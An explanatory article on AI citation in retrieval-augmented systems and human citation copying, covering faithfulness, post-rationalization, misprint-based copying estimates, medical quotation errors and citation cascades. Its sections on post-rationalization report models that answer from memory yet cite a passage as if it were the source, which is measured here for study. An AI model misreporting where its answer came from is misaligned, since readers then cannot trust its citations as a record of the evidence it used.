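# Do AI Systems Cite Sources That Support Their Claims, or Sources That Merely Match Them?

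## Being on topic, supporting a claim, and being the source of an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word or word-piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many chatbots and AI search tools run on such models, and many of them cite sources, usually with a number or link at the end of a sentence. A reader who follows the link should find evidence for the sentence, but whether they do depends on how the system chose the source. It may have chosen a page because the page supports the claim, or because the page mentions the same names or often appears alongside that claim in other people's writing. Both ways of choosing often lead to the same page, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

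### From a question to a citation

Most systems that cite sources use a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranked the passages by how well their lists matched the question's. The weight of passage z for question x was proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the two lists and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The formula has no separate term for whether a passage answers the question, so this affects the ranking only to the extent that training has moved passages that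 do so higher.

A language model, the generator, then wrote the answer from the top-ranked passages. It could also draw on what it had retained from training, which Lewis and colleagues call parametric memory. On one set of questions that people had asked Google, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, so memory may not explain the whole figure. Still, when a correct answer appears alongside passages, the system may have made little use of them.

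Current pipelines have more stages. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the one they supplied to entrants in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. Two retrievers each fetch 1,000 candidates, a formula merges their rankings, and further models reorder the result and keep the top 100. The generator then writes at most 400 words and links each sentence to the passages meant to support it.

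The passages reach the model as ordinary text. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contains an instruction to write an accurate answer with citations, followed by numbered passages with their titles, and then the question. The model writes a sentence and puts a passage number after it. It generates that number like any other word, by predicting what should come next.

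Other systems add citations in a second pass, after the answer has been drafted. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish these post-hoc citations from those a model writes along with the answer. Gao and colleagues tried an extreme version of the post-hoc approach, in which they had ChatGPT answer without any passages and then gave each sentence the best-matching passage from a search. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers scored nearly as well for correctness as answers written from passages (38.3 against 40.4), but the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT wrote from passages.

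A model can also write references from memory, without searching for sources. Researchers have studied this far less than citation from outside sources. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that use outside sources and 25 that rely on memory. Of the 126, 58% fetch sources before writing and 18% fetch them afterwards.

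Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, because human checkers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the other answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, argue that post-hoc citations are unfaithful by design. Saxena's group is judging whether a source supports a claim, while Wallat's group is judging whether the model used the source to produce it.

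### Relevance, support and use

Wallat and colleagues distinguish these relations with an example. Someone asks a system for the capital of Germany. Its search returns one document that states that Berlin is the capital and another that only praises Berlin's nightlife, and the system answers "Berlin".

Both documents are about Berlin, so both have some topical relevance. Relevance comes in degrees, and a relevant document may not support the claim at all. The TREC assessors graded relevance on a five-point scale, giving a 1 to passages that were related to the request but answered no part of it. They checked separately whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it.

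A source supports a claim if it states or entails it, which is a stricter relation than being on topic. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that most later work has adopted: a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would accept "According to P, s". Their example is the sentence that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source never mentions his age, but it supports the sentence because his age can be worked out from his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968. A program that matched words would also find this passage, but only because the number 25 appears in his birth date. The test doesn't measure whether a claim is true, since a source that is wrong can support a false claim.

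Causal use concerns where the answer came from. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it backs the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce the output. They had training documents mainly in mind for influence, but the distinction carries over to documents in a prompt. Wallat and colleagues use it to separate citation correctness, which is support, from citation faithfulness. On their definition a citation is faithful if

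1. the cited document is among those the system retrieved,
2. the document supports the claim, and
3. the document causally influenced the claim.

The claim here is the full proposition, "Berlin is the capital of Germany", even where the marker follows the single word "Berlin".

A model cites faithfully if it reads the answer in the capital document and cites that document. If it produces "Berlin" from memory and then picks the same document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model picks the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

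Readers can't detect post-rationalization from the answer alone, because a model that used the source and one that answered from memory produce the same text, so detecting it requires an intervention. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model reported the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, and the share mostly rose with size within one model family. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

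These rates depend a good deal on the intervention. For the largest model of that family, the share was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 17.6% when it was more than a century away, presumably because an absurd date is easier to override. In a quarter of its records, the same model responded differently, giving both the passage's date and the one from its training and flagging an apparent error in the source. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems.

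It is also unclear what "influenced" means. A model with Berlin in memory and the capital document in its prompt can get the answer from either. If researchers delete the document, the answer stays the same, which suggests that the document had no effect. But the answer may change if they replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the document, which suggests that the model was relying on it. Abbas and colleagues found that measuring the effect of deleting single passages was only slightly better than chance at identifying the claims that their swaps had marked as coming from memory. Until researchers agree on which intervention counts, they should state which test they used alongside any figure for unfaithful citations.

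Researchers disagree about whether a correct citation must also be faithful, meaning that the model used the cited source to produce its answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, think that models should cite a relevant document even for things they already know, because citations exist so that readers can check. Wallat and colleagues would have the model omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. The first view seems right for a single checkable fact, since a document that names a country's capital confirms the answer however the model produced it. The second view is stronger when checking is hard and readers take citations as a sign that the system weighed the evidence it found, because an answer from memory might have been the same whatever the search returned.

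### What can pass for support

A system could cite well much of the time without checking whether a source supports a claim. It could rely on co-occurrence, which is when words, names or sources appear together for whatever reason. Three kinds of co-occurrence matter here.

The simplest link between a claim and a document that supports it is shared wording. A document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany will almost certainly contain the words "Berlin", "capital" and "Germany", so a search for those words will tend to find it. Buchmann and Gurevych tested this with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They gave it a question, its correct answer and 20 documents. BM25 picked the right document 98.5% of the time on a dataset where the answer appears verbatim in the evidence, and 68.3% of the time on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where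 the answer has no wording to match.

Authors who discuss a finding also often cite the same two or three papers together because those papers bear on the finding. A paper cited alongside a good source is therefore often a good source too, though authors may have cited it for its method or for a contrary result.

The last kind is frequency in the training data. If thousands of papers cite one work for a claim, a model that reproduces the most common pairing will usually name a work that makes the claim. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that references GPT-4.1 wrote from memory became more accurate as the cited work's citation count rose, and were nearly word-perfect above about 1,200 citations. This measures the accuracy of titles and authors, not whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. Similarly, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that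 how often the terms of a question and its answer appear together in training text was the best predictor of correct answers on two of three datasets. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that models are biased towards learning co-occurrence rather than the underlying fact. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of guessing that a person with an Italian name was born in Rome, which is reasonable without a record of the birthplace but a bad basis for an answer when a record is available.

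Co-occurrence and support coincide so often that most correct citations are not evidence of how the system chose them. A system that selects by support would cite the capital document almost every time, and so would one that selects by the word "Berlin". The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1. By Bayes' rule, observations with a ratio of 1 don't change the odds between the two explanations, however many we collect.

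The night-life document is more useful because it contains the name but doesn't support the claim. A system that chooses sources by matching words would probably cite it, while one that chooses them for their support probably wouldn't. A source that supports the claim in different words also works as a test. Both tests need a comparison, such as the same document with the name removed, because systems sometimes cite a wrong document for no particular reason. Wallat and colleagues created cases like the night-life document by adding words from an answer to documents that did not support it.

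### Scoring support

Two measures of citation correctness recur throughout the literature. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation recall as the share of an answer's checkable sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose a system with the two Berlin documents writes three sentences:

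| Sentence | Documents cited | Fully supported? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | capital, night-life | yes | 1 of 2 |
| It has the best night-life. | capital, night-life | yes | 1 of 2 |
| It lies on the river Spree. | none | no | none given |

Recall is 2/3, because citations support two of the three sentences. Precision is 2/4. Both measures are needed, because a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues add a rule for partial support. If a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page for each benefit, both citations count as supporting, because together they support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. Saxena and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the share of a known list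 of correct sources that the system cited.

Liu and colleagues had people make these judgments, which is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether one follows from the other. To measure recall, they give the model the cited passages, joined together, as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. The model returns 1 if the sentence follows and 0 if it does not, so it cannot register partial support. For precision, they count a citation as irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the remaining passages still do. The model agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

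A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, showed GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time and asked for a label of full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Its labels matched 56% of those that human assessors assigned from scratch. A judge may also rely on surface matching, as *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports of a very small model that scored citations in a fact-checking contest. Such a judge can mistake a matching source for a supporting one, which is the error it is meant to detect.

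Abbas and colleagues tested whether entailment scores could identify the claims that came from memory. On all six models the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and three further entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the check itself, since a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with its answer. But after the swap, no passage cited for a claim from memory contained the date the model had given. A careful reader would have caught the mismatch, so part of the failure must be due to the entailment models. The explanation is stronger when the documents are unaltered. The capital document then supports "Berlin" whether or not the model read it, so even a perfect judge of support would score the citation the same in both cases.

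## How often scientists copy references or misquote papers

A correct reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether the author read the cited work or copied the reference from another paper, but a misprint can reveal which happened. If a later paper gives exactly the same wrong page number as an earlier one, its author probably copied the number from a reference list. Similarly, a model that repeats a false date planted in a passage must have taken the date from that passage.

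### Misprints as traces of copying

Simkin and Roychowdhury counted misprinted references in a citation database for *Read before you cite!* (2003). Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

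Authors might have made the same slip independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury first put the chance of this at one in 10,000, wrongly reasoning that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit can take 10,000 forms, when it can take only 36. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), they improved the estimate by counting more than fifty likely misprints for a typical reference, including missing, added and swapped digits, and assumed that a particular one has a one in fifty chance. It should then appear about four times among 196 misprints. For it to appear 78 times by chance, about 40% of everyone who slipped would have to make the same slip.

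The simplest estimate of copying needs only two numbers, the total number of misprinted citations, T, and the number of distinct misprints, D. Whoever first made each of the 45 misprints may have been working from the original paper, so Simkin and Roychowdhury gave those authors the benefit of the doubt. The other 151 repeated an existing misprint and so must have copied it. The share of citers who consulted the original, R, is then

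R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

This reasoning is biased because some of the 45 probably copied the reference and added an error of their own. If copiers and readers mistype equally often, only about a quarter of the 45 had consulted the original, and readers make up about 5% of the misprinted citations. Readers are more common among citations in general, because a copier can inherit a misprint or make a new one, while a reader can only make a new one.

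The two biases nearly cancel. Each misprint spread to an average of 151/45, or about 3.4, further papers. Authors probably copy a correct reference about as often as a misprinted one, so for each citer who consulted the original, about 3.4 should have copied. R is then 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23 again.

The remaining error comes from copiers who introduce new misprints. To correct for it, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a stochastic model, in which chance decides each step:

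1. A new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work.
2. With probability R, the citer takes the details from the original. Otherwise the citer copies them from that paper's list.
3. In both cases, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M.

Suppose the work has N citations, T of them misprinted. The next citation will contain a misprint with probability

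M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N.

The first term is the chance of a new misprint, and the rest is the chance of faithfully copying an old one. In the long run the misprinted share, T/N, settles at M/(R + M − RM). New misprints appear at rate M, so D = NM, and solving for R gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, the formula gives an R of 0.22. The formula is accurate only in the long run, and even 4,301 citations are too few. It understates copying because misprints take time to build up. Correcting for this lowers R to 0.17. The researchers also simulated the model a million times with values of R from 0 to 0.9 and counted how often each value produced exactly 196 misprints, which gave a median estimate of 0.15.

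They did the same for eleven other famous papers, nearly all in physics. The median estimates of R ranged from 10% to 49%. When they pooled the papers, assuming that R was the same for all, the median was 18%, with a 95% probability that R was below 34%. Their conclusion that authors copy about 70–90% of citations fits ten of the twelve papers. For the other two, the estimated shares were 63% and 51%. The data were statistically consistent with a single R of 20%, but with twelve papers the test could have detected only large differences in R.

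### Copying a reference without reading the paper

*Read before you cite!* opens with the claim that only about 20% of citers read the original. The press repeated it, with New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* saying that "no one read the paper" in at least 77% of the misprinted cases. But a footnote in the study defines a reader as anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-maintained database, when compiling the reference list. This definition counts someone who took the details from a database without opening the paper as a reader, but not someone who studied the paper closely and then copied the reference from a colleague.

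Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that such careful copiers are rare. Anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the original would probably notice the error, and before the internet it took no more effort to type a reference from the original than from a list. They later admitted that they couldn't prove this, and defended it as the simplest explanation. The argument is reasonable for authors who had to find the paper, but weaker for those who already had a copy or had read it years earlier, which must be common with famous papers.

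Authors also copy references from their own earlier papers. In the Kosterlitz–Thouless data, 39 of the repeated misprints came from papers that shared an author with another paper containing the same misprint. Removing them raises the simple estimate of R from 23% to 29%. *Dissemination network of referencing errors* (Liang and Zhong, 2023) reports an extreme case in which 13 papers with an author in common gave the same wrong volume and page for one work between 1999 and 2007. The shared author may have read the work long before.

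The database introduced some of the misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of them against the citing articles and found that 16 were correct there. These database errors add noise, but they are too few to explain most of the repetition.

Sometimes, too, nobody can have read the cited work. Simkin (2021) recounts in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* how a made-up reference in a publisher's template collected about 400 citations, some in publications that did not use the template.

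### Later checks on the 80% figure

The closest replications use two much more heavily cited biochemistry papers. *Scientists' referencing (mis)behavior revealed by the dissemination network of referencing errors* (Liang, Zhong and Rousseau, 2014) examined 16,622 errors in references to a 1970 paper by Laemmli. Liang and Zhong then studied 1,678 errors in references to a 1951 paper by Lowry and colleagues, the most cited paper in the world. Both studies traced identical errors from paper to paper, which confirms that some scientists copy references.

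They did not estimate how many citations authors had copied, but their counts allow a rough check. The ratio of distinct to total misprints (D/T) is 649/1,678, or 39%, for the Lowry paper and 559/16,622, or 3%, for the Laemmli paper. The misprint model cannot easily explain a figure as low as Laemmli's. Even if every citing author copies the reference, the model's expected ratio of total to distinct misprints cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of citations. The Laemmli paper had 224,000 citations by 2012, which gives a limit of about 12, but the observed ratio is about 30. An early misprint may have been copied unusually often by chance, or the same error may have arisen independently many times, either among authors or in the database.

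References with both the volume and the page wrong are better evidence, because two authors are very unlikely to make the same double error by chance. The 665 such references to Lowry contained 370 distinct errors, and the 463 to Laemmli contained 225, which would put R at about one half, well above Simkin and Roychowdhury's one fifth. This estimate may be too high, because databases correct some errors, and if they correct the most common ones first, the remaining errors will understate how much copying occurred. Copying is therefore well established, but the 80% figure is uncertain.

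Two studies of citation networks reached similar figures by other methods. In *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2013) removed every citation from paper A to paper C where A could also reach C through other papers, for instance by citing B, which cites C. A's author could have copied these citations from a reference list. This removed about 80% of the citations in a collection of about 27,000 papers on theoretical high-energy physics. Clough and colleagues call this strong evidence that the remaining citations are more likely to reflect reading, but acknowledge that the removed ones include an unknown number of good citations. An author who reads B, follows its reference to C, reads C and cites both leaves the same pattern as one who copies, so the 80% is closer to an upper limit on this kind of copying than to an estimate of it. The same procedure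 removed only 15% of citations between US patents, where citations serve a legal purpose and independent examiners check them.

*Modelling Citation Networks* (Goldberg, Anthony and Evans, 2014) fitted a model to the same physics papers and concluded that authors found about 80% of the works they cited by following the reference lists of other papers. Researchers ordinarily find papers this way, and it doesn't show that they didn't read them. The two network studies share an author and a dataset, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

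All of this evidence comes from heavily cited papers or from physics. Misprints are so rare that only famous papers have enough of them to study, and authors may cite famous papers out of habit more readily than others. Simkin and Roychowdhury expect less copying for obscure papers, because a citer is more likely to come across the paper itself than a reference to it. They applied this reasoning to a physics journal and estimated that about a third of citers consult the original, but the estimate relies on the model's assumption about how people find papers and uses no misprint data for obscure ones.

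Their data also date from 2002 and early 2003. Many authors now use reference managers, programs that import a paper's details from a database and format the reference list. *An analysis of citing and referencing habits across all scholarly disciplines* (2022) examined 729 articles from 147 journals and found that bibliographic errors persist despite these programs. It did not measure copying, and misprints may no longer be a good measure of it. Authors leave no misprint when they import a correct record without opening the paper or paste a correct reference from another list. Most of the double errors in references to the Lowry and Laemmli papers date from the 1980s and 1990s, although one widely copied Lowry error appeared as late as 2017.

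### Can copying alone make a paper famous?

If authors copy references, a paper with many citations appears in many reference lists and so gains more citations, a process called cumulative advantage. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2005) proposed a model based only on this process, without considering the quality of the papers. In the model, each author picks m papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with probability p.

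A paper with K citations can gain another in two ways. An author may pick it directly, or may pick one of the K papers that cite it and copy the reference. If there are N papers, the expected number of citations it gains from each new paper is

m(1 + pK)/N.

With m = 5 and p = 0.14, a paper with 500 citations gains new ones 71 times as fast as a paper with none.

In *Theory of citing* (2011), they compared these settings with the citations to about 18,500 papers published in the journal *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994. Forty-four of the papers had at least 500 citations. If each citation had gone to a random paper, the chance of a given paper reaching 500 would have been below one in 10^500. With copying it is one in 420, which predicts about 44 such papers. (An earlier version of the analysis had over 24,000 papers, but 5,735 of them turned out to be misprinted references to other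 papers.)

The researchers chose m and p to match the data, so the good fit does not show that scientists cite at random. The model also makes the oldest papers the most cited, whereas real citation counts vary widely among papers of the same age. Simkin and Roychowdhury fixed this in *A mathematical theory of citing* (2007) by having authors in the model pick recent papers.

Some scientists also write far more highly cited papers than chance allows, and Simkin accepts that this contradicts the random model. In his revised version, authors are more likely to copy a reference if the cited scientist already has many citations. This version produces repeatedly successful scientists without assuming any differences in talent. But he also reports that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics, are on a list of the most cited scientists that includes only 0.93%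 of mathematicians, which could not have happened if citing were completely random.

These models weaken citation counts as evidence of quality, since copying would make a few papers famous even if all papers were equally good. Counts are better evidence of topical relevance, because real authors choose their first few papers by subject and copy from reference lists on that subject, so a copied reference will usually be on topic. But if four in five citers copied the reference, 1,000 citations reflect only about 200 separate decisions to consult the paper, while the training data of a language model trained on the citing papers includes all 1,000. An early misreading can also spread along with the copied reference.

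### How often the cited paper fails to support the claim

Medical researchers have read cited papers to measure directly how often those papers support the claims attached to them. They call it a quotation error when a source does not support the claim, even if the citing author only paraphrased the source.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies covering about 7,000 references and estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error and 11.9% a major one (95% confidence interval 8.4% to 16.6%). The update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies with about 32,000 quotations, meaning individual places where an article cites a source. The total error rate was 16.9% and the major error rate was 8.0% (6.4% to 10.0%).

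The drop reflects a change in method and is not evidence that authors have become more careful. Many of the studies had reported only the number of references they checked, but articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average. In the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations for those studies, which made the denominators larger. When they applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the total error rate was 17.0%. They found no trend in error rates since the 1980s. The new method may overcorrect. If a study had checked only one quotation per reference, the adjustment would add quotations that nobody had examined and count them as correct. In the 17 studies that needed no adjustment, the major error rate was 10.5%.

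Coders generally called a quotation error major if the source did not back the claim at all. In one early study, authors had written that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the condition, so the sources did not even match the claim's topic. An error was minor if it left the claim mostly intact, as when an author referred to 42 patients and the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also counted secondary quotations as errors, where an author cites a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, though the review may well support the claim.

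Coders agreed fairly well in the seven of the 46 studies that reported a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. The average was 0.73. Agreement may be much worse for minor errors, since the only separate kappa for them in the 2015 review was 0.26. The major error rate is therefore more trustworthy than the total. Rates still vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could plausibly find a major error rate anywhere from 2% to 26%.

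Error rates are no lower in other fields. A study of 306 references in ecology, which Jergas and Baethge cite, found that 7.2% did not support the claim and another 11.1% were ambiguous. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals 'wrong or misleading'* (2020) reports that one in four of about 250 citations checked in *Science*, *Nature* and three other leading journals was incorrect, was misleading or offered no evidence for the claim.

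The copying and error rates suggest that people who copy a reference usually end up with a source that gives at least some support, because earlier authors mostly chose suitable papers. If authors in medicine also copy 80% of their citations, and we assume pessimistically that every major error is in a copied one, then only 10% of copied citations are seriously wrong. This estimate is rough, because the fields differ and the 80% is uncertain.

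### Which human figures to compare with AI systems

The major error rate per quotation, about 8%, is the fairest human figure to compare with the share of an AI system's citations that give no support. The total error rate of 16.9% is closer to the share that lack full support, although secondary quotations inflate it. Human authors in medicine would have a citation precision of roughly 83% if only full support counts and 92% if partial support counts too. The 11.9% figure from 2015 is less suitable because it is mostly a rate per reference, and an author who cites one reference three times has three chances to misuse it.

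These studies did not measure citation recall for human authors. The coders looked at the citations that authors had given but did not count claims that should have had a citation and lacked one.

The 70–90% copying rate also isn't comparable with the share of AI citations that are unfaithful. A citation is unfaithful if the source didn't influence the claim, but a misprint shows only where the author got the volume and page number. A scientist may have based an argument on a paper and still copied its reference from a colleague.

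Even the error rates of humans and AI systems are hard to compare, because the tasks differ. A medical author may be summarizing a whole article from memory, while a retrieval-augmented system often restates a sentence from a short passage in its prompt. The system's task is easier, so an equal error rate would not mean it was equally reliable. In a fair test, the same coders would judge human and AI citations for the same kinds of claims, without knowing which were which.

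## Claims that spread by citation without data

A source can make the claim it is cited for and still contain no evidence, because its own author took the claim from another source. The coders who checked medical papers for quotation errors would generally have accepted such a citation, since they compared each claim only with the source cited for it. Finding out whether any data support a claim requires following the references back until they end. Researchers who have done this for whole literatures have found citation cascades, in which a claim spreads through a chain of citations, few or none of which add evidence.

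### A belief about a muscle disease

Later work builds on a study by the neurologist Greenberg (2009), *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. It traced the belief that muscle fibers in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 articles had presented this belief as likely or as established fact.

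Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements that beta amyloid or two closely related molecules were abnormally present in these patients' muscle, and found them in 242. He recorded the 675 citations attached to those statements and built a network with papers as nodes and citations as links. He calls it a claim-specific network because it leaves out the papers' other citations. He also noted which papers reported data on the question and whether each citation supported the claim.

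Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the belief, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six papers reported data that weakened or refuted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Their biopsies typically contain thousands of fibers, but 28 patients had no affected fibers and the other seven had five or fewer. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Greenberg calls this citation bias, meaning that authors systematically ignore papers that conflict with a claim. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the neglected ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the bias. The laboratory never cited one of those two again, although it cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

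His second distortion is amplification, in which a belief grows because authors cite papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, compared with 21 critical ones. Supportive citation paths, or chains leading from one paper to the next, rose 777-fold to 220,553, and a single review lay on 63% of them. Path counts exaggerate the growth because a new paper that cites a review adds a path for every chain that already starts there, so the plain citation counts are easier to interpret.

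Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways in which citations make a claim appear to be fact when nobody has established it. For example, 27 papers discussed the idea that beta amyloid builds up before the other abnormalities appear, and backed it with 37 citations. Nine of the citations led to papers that contained no statement about timing. Others led to papers that proposed the idea only as a hypothesis. One paper stated that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that they come first. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact "transmutation".

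A reader who checked the citations one at a time would catch the dead ends and, with some care, the transmutation, but would miss the amplification, because the reviews do state the claim, and the bias, because an uncited paper leaves no citation to check. An automated judge that compares sentences with cited passages would catch and miss the same problems.

Greenberg did no experiments on whether the belief is true, and a single belief can't show how common cascades are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) gives a second medical example, describing a network analysis of 51 studies of operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The only comparative study, which questioned whether the operation helps, received two citations. A 1944 lecture on chest surgery, which includes one barely relevant case report, received 14. Nothing in the lecture's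 title would bring it up in a literature search, so Treasure concludes that authors passed the reference along, which is the same copying that misprints reveal. He had criticized the operation since 2007, so he too was examining a belief he already doubted.

### Two statistics about irrigation

A much larger study, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025), examines two claims common in writing on food and water, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. The researchers compiled 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that made one of these claims or had been cited for it, 768 on food and 2,925 on water. They searched a full-text database of publications, read the results to find the claims, and then added and read the works cited for them.

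They sorted the documents into five types. The last column of the table below shows what someone would probably conclude if they checked only whether the cited document states the figure.

| Type | What the document does | Verdict of a one-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | makes the claim and produces data for it | pass |
| Citation backup | makes the claim and cites another document | pass |
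| No citation | makes the claim with neither data nor a citation | pass |
| No claim | does not contain the figure | fail |
| Not available | the team could not obtain it | unknown |

Like Greenberg, Puy and colleagues counted citation paths. If document A cites B for the claim and B cites C, there are three paths: A→B, B→C and A→B→C. The last path matters most here because A's claim has only as much support as C provides.

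About 30% of the documents in each network are endpoints, where the chain of citations stops. Only about 1.5% of these endpoints, or roughly 17 documents across both networks, provide original data. In the food network, 40% of paths lead to dead ends and another 40% lead to documents that state the figure without data or a citation. In the water network, each share is 30%. Adding the two shares in each network gives the study's headline result that 60–80% of paths lead to no data. One dead end is the United Nations' 2014 *World Water Development Report*, which at least six documents cite for a 40% figure that it does not contain.

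The headline result is less exact than it seems because the formula in the study's methods measures a share of documents, not of paths. It divides the number of documents from which a reader can reach a given kind of endpoint by the total number of documents. A document that cites both a dead end and an unsupported statement counts towards both shares, so adding the shares counts it twice. The endpoints are included in the total but never count towards either share, which lowers both. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, but only a very large error would make data the usual end of a chain.

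The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It holds relevant data, but for food those data cover only 47 countries from 1995 onward, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and most of the values are carried over from earlier years or otherwise filled in.

Authors also drop qualifiers when they cite a claim. One document states that irrigated agriculture produces "40–45%" of the world's food, and a later one cites it for 40%. Other authors turned "up to 40%" into 40%, or water withdrawn into water consumed, which is a different quantity because much of the withdrawn water flows back. Authors restated hedged claims as facts on 9% of paths, but on about 8% they added a hedge to a flat claim that had none in the source. For these two numbers, authors were careless about certainty in both directions, and there is little sign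 of the steady hardening that Greenberg described.

The numbers could still be true. Puy and colleagues recalculated both from the available datasets and models, varying each uncertain input over its published range. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize production came out between 18% and 50%, with 80% of the simulations below 40%. Its share of water withdrawals came out between 45% and 90%, with the middle 95% of simulations between 70% and 85%. The familiar food figure is therefore probably somewhat high and the water figure, if anything, low. The researchers think even these ranges are too narrow, because many of the models use the same map of irrigated land.

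### How much repetition should count

More than 3,000 documents repeat these figures. How much that should raise our confidence in the figures depends on whether each document's author could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness who looks into such claims is right 65% of the time. If the witness reports that the claim is true, the odds rise by a factor of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the probability goes from 50% to 65%. If three such witnesses look into it independently and all report that it is true, the odds rise by a factor of 1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86, or about 6.4, and the probability reaches 86%.

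If the second and third witnesses only copied the first, they would have given the same report whether the claim was true or false. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 65% no matter how many copies there are.

Most real cases fall in between. Three journalists may rely on one official but each take their own notes and make their own mistakes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how much weight three agreeing reports should carry in such cases, using the same 65% reliability. The correlation in the table measures how closely the correctness of two reports from the same source is linked. The probabilities follow from the paper's weights and even starting odds.

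| Correlation between reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 report | 65% |

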